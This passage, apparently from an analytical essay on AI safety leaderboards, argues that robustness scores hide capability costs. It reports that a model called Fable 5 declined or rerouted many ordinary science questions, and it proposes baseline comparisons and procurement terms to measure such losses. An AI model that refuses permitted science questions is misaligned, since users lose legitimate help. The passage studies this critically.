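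These results measure how well a model is protected, but not how much capability it loses as a result. A model that refused every question about chemistry would get a perfect score on the chemical part of the leaderboard. Fable 5 held up against every attack, but its GPQA results showed that it also declined or rerouted a large share of ordinary science questions. Someone who read only the leaderboard would see the benefit of its classifiers but not the refusals and rerouting.

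The two indexes can't show a capability cost, even together, because neither has a baseline. Outsiders also can't reliably attribute refusals to particular safeguards, because when a classifier blocks a request before the model sees it, nobody learns whether the model would have refused too.

Open-weight models are an exception because an outsider can run one with and without a classifier on the same tasks and measure the difference. The result applies only to that model and classifier, but it could show whether a widely used classifier tends to block a tenth or a hundredth of legitimate virology questions. Customers with access to a less restricted version of a closed model could run the same comparison if their contracts allowed it.

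Large customers could also demand the missing figures. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI suggests that governments make meeting its minimum standard for safeguards a condition of buying AI. A government could put the reporting template in the same contract and ask for temporary access to the baseline version so that its own testers could check the entries. This would apply only to companies that want government contracts, but it would not require a new law.
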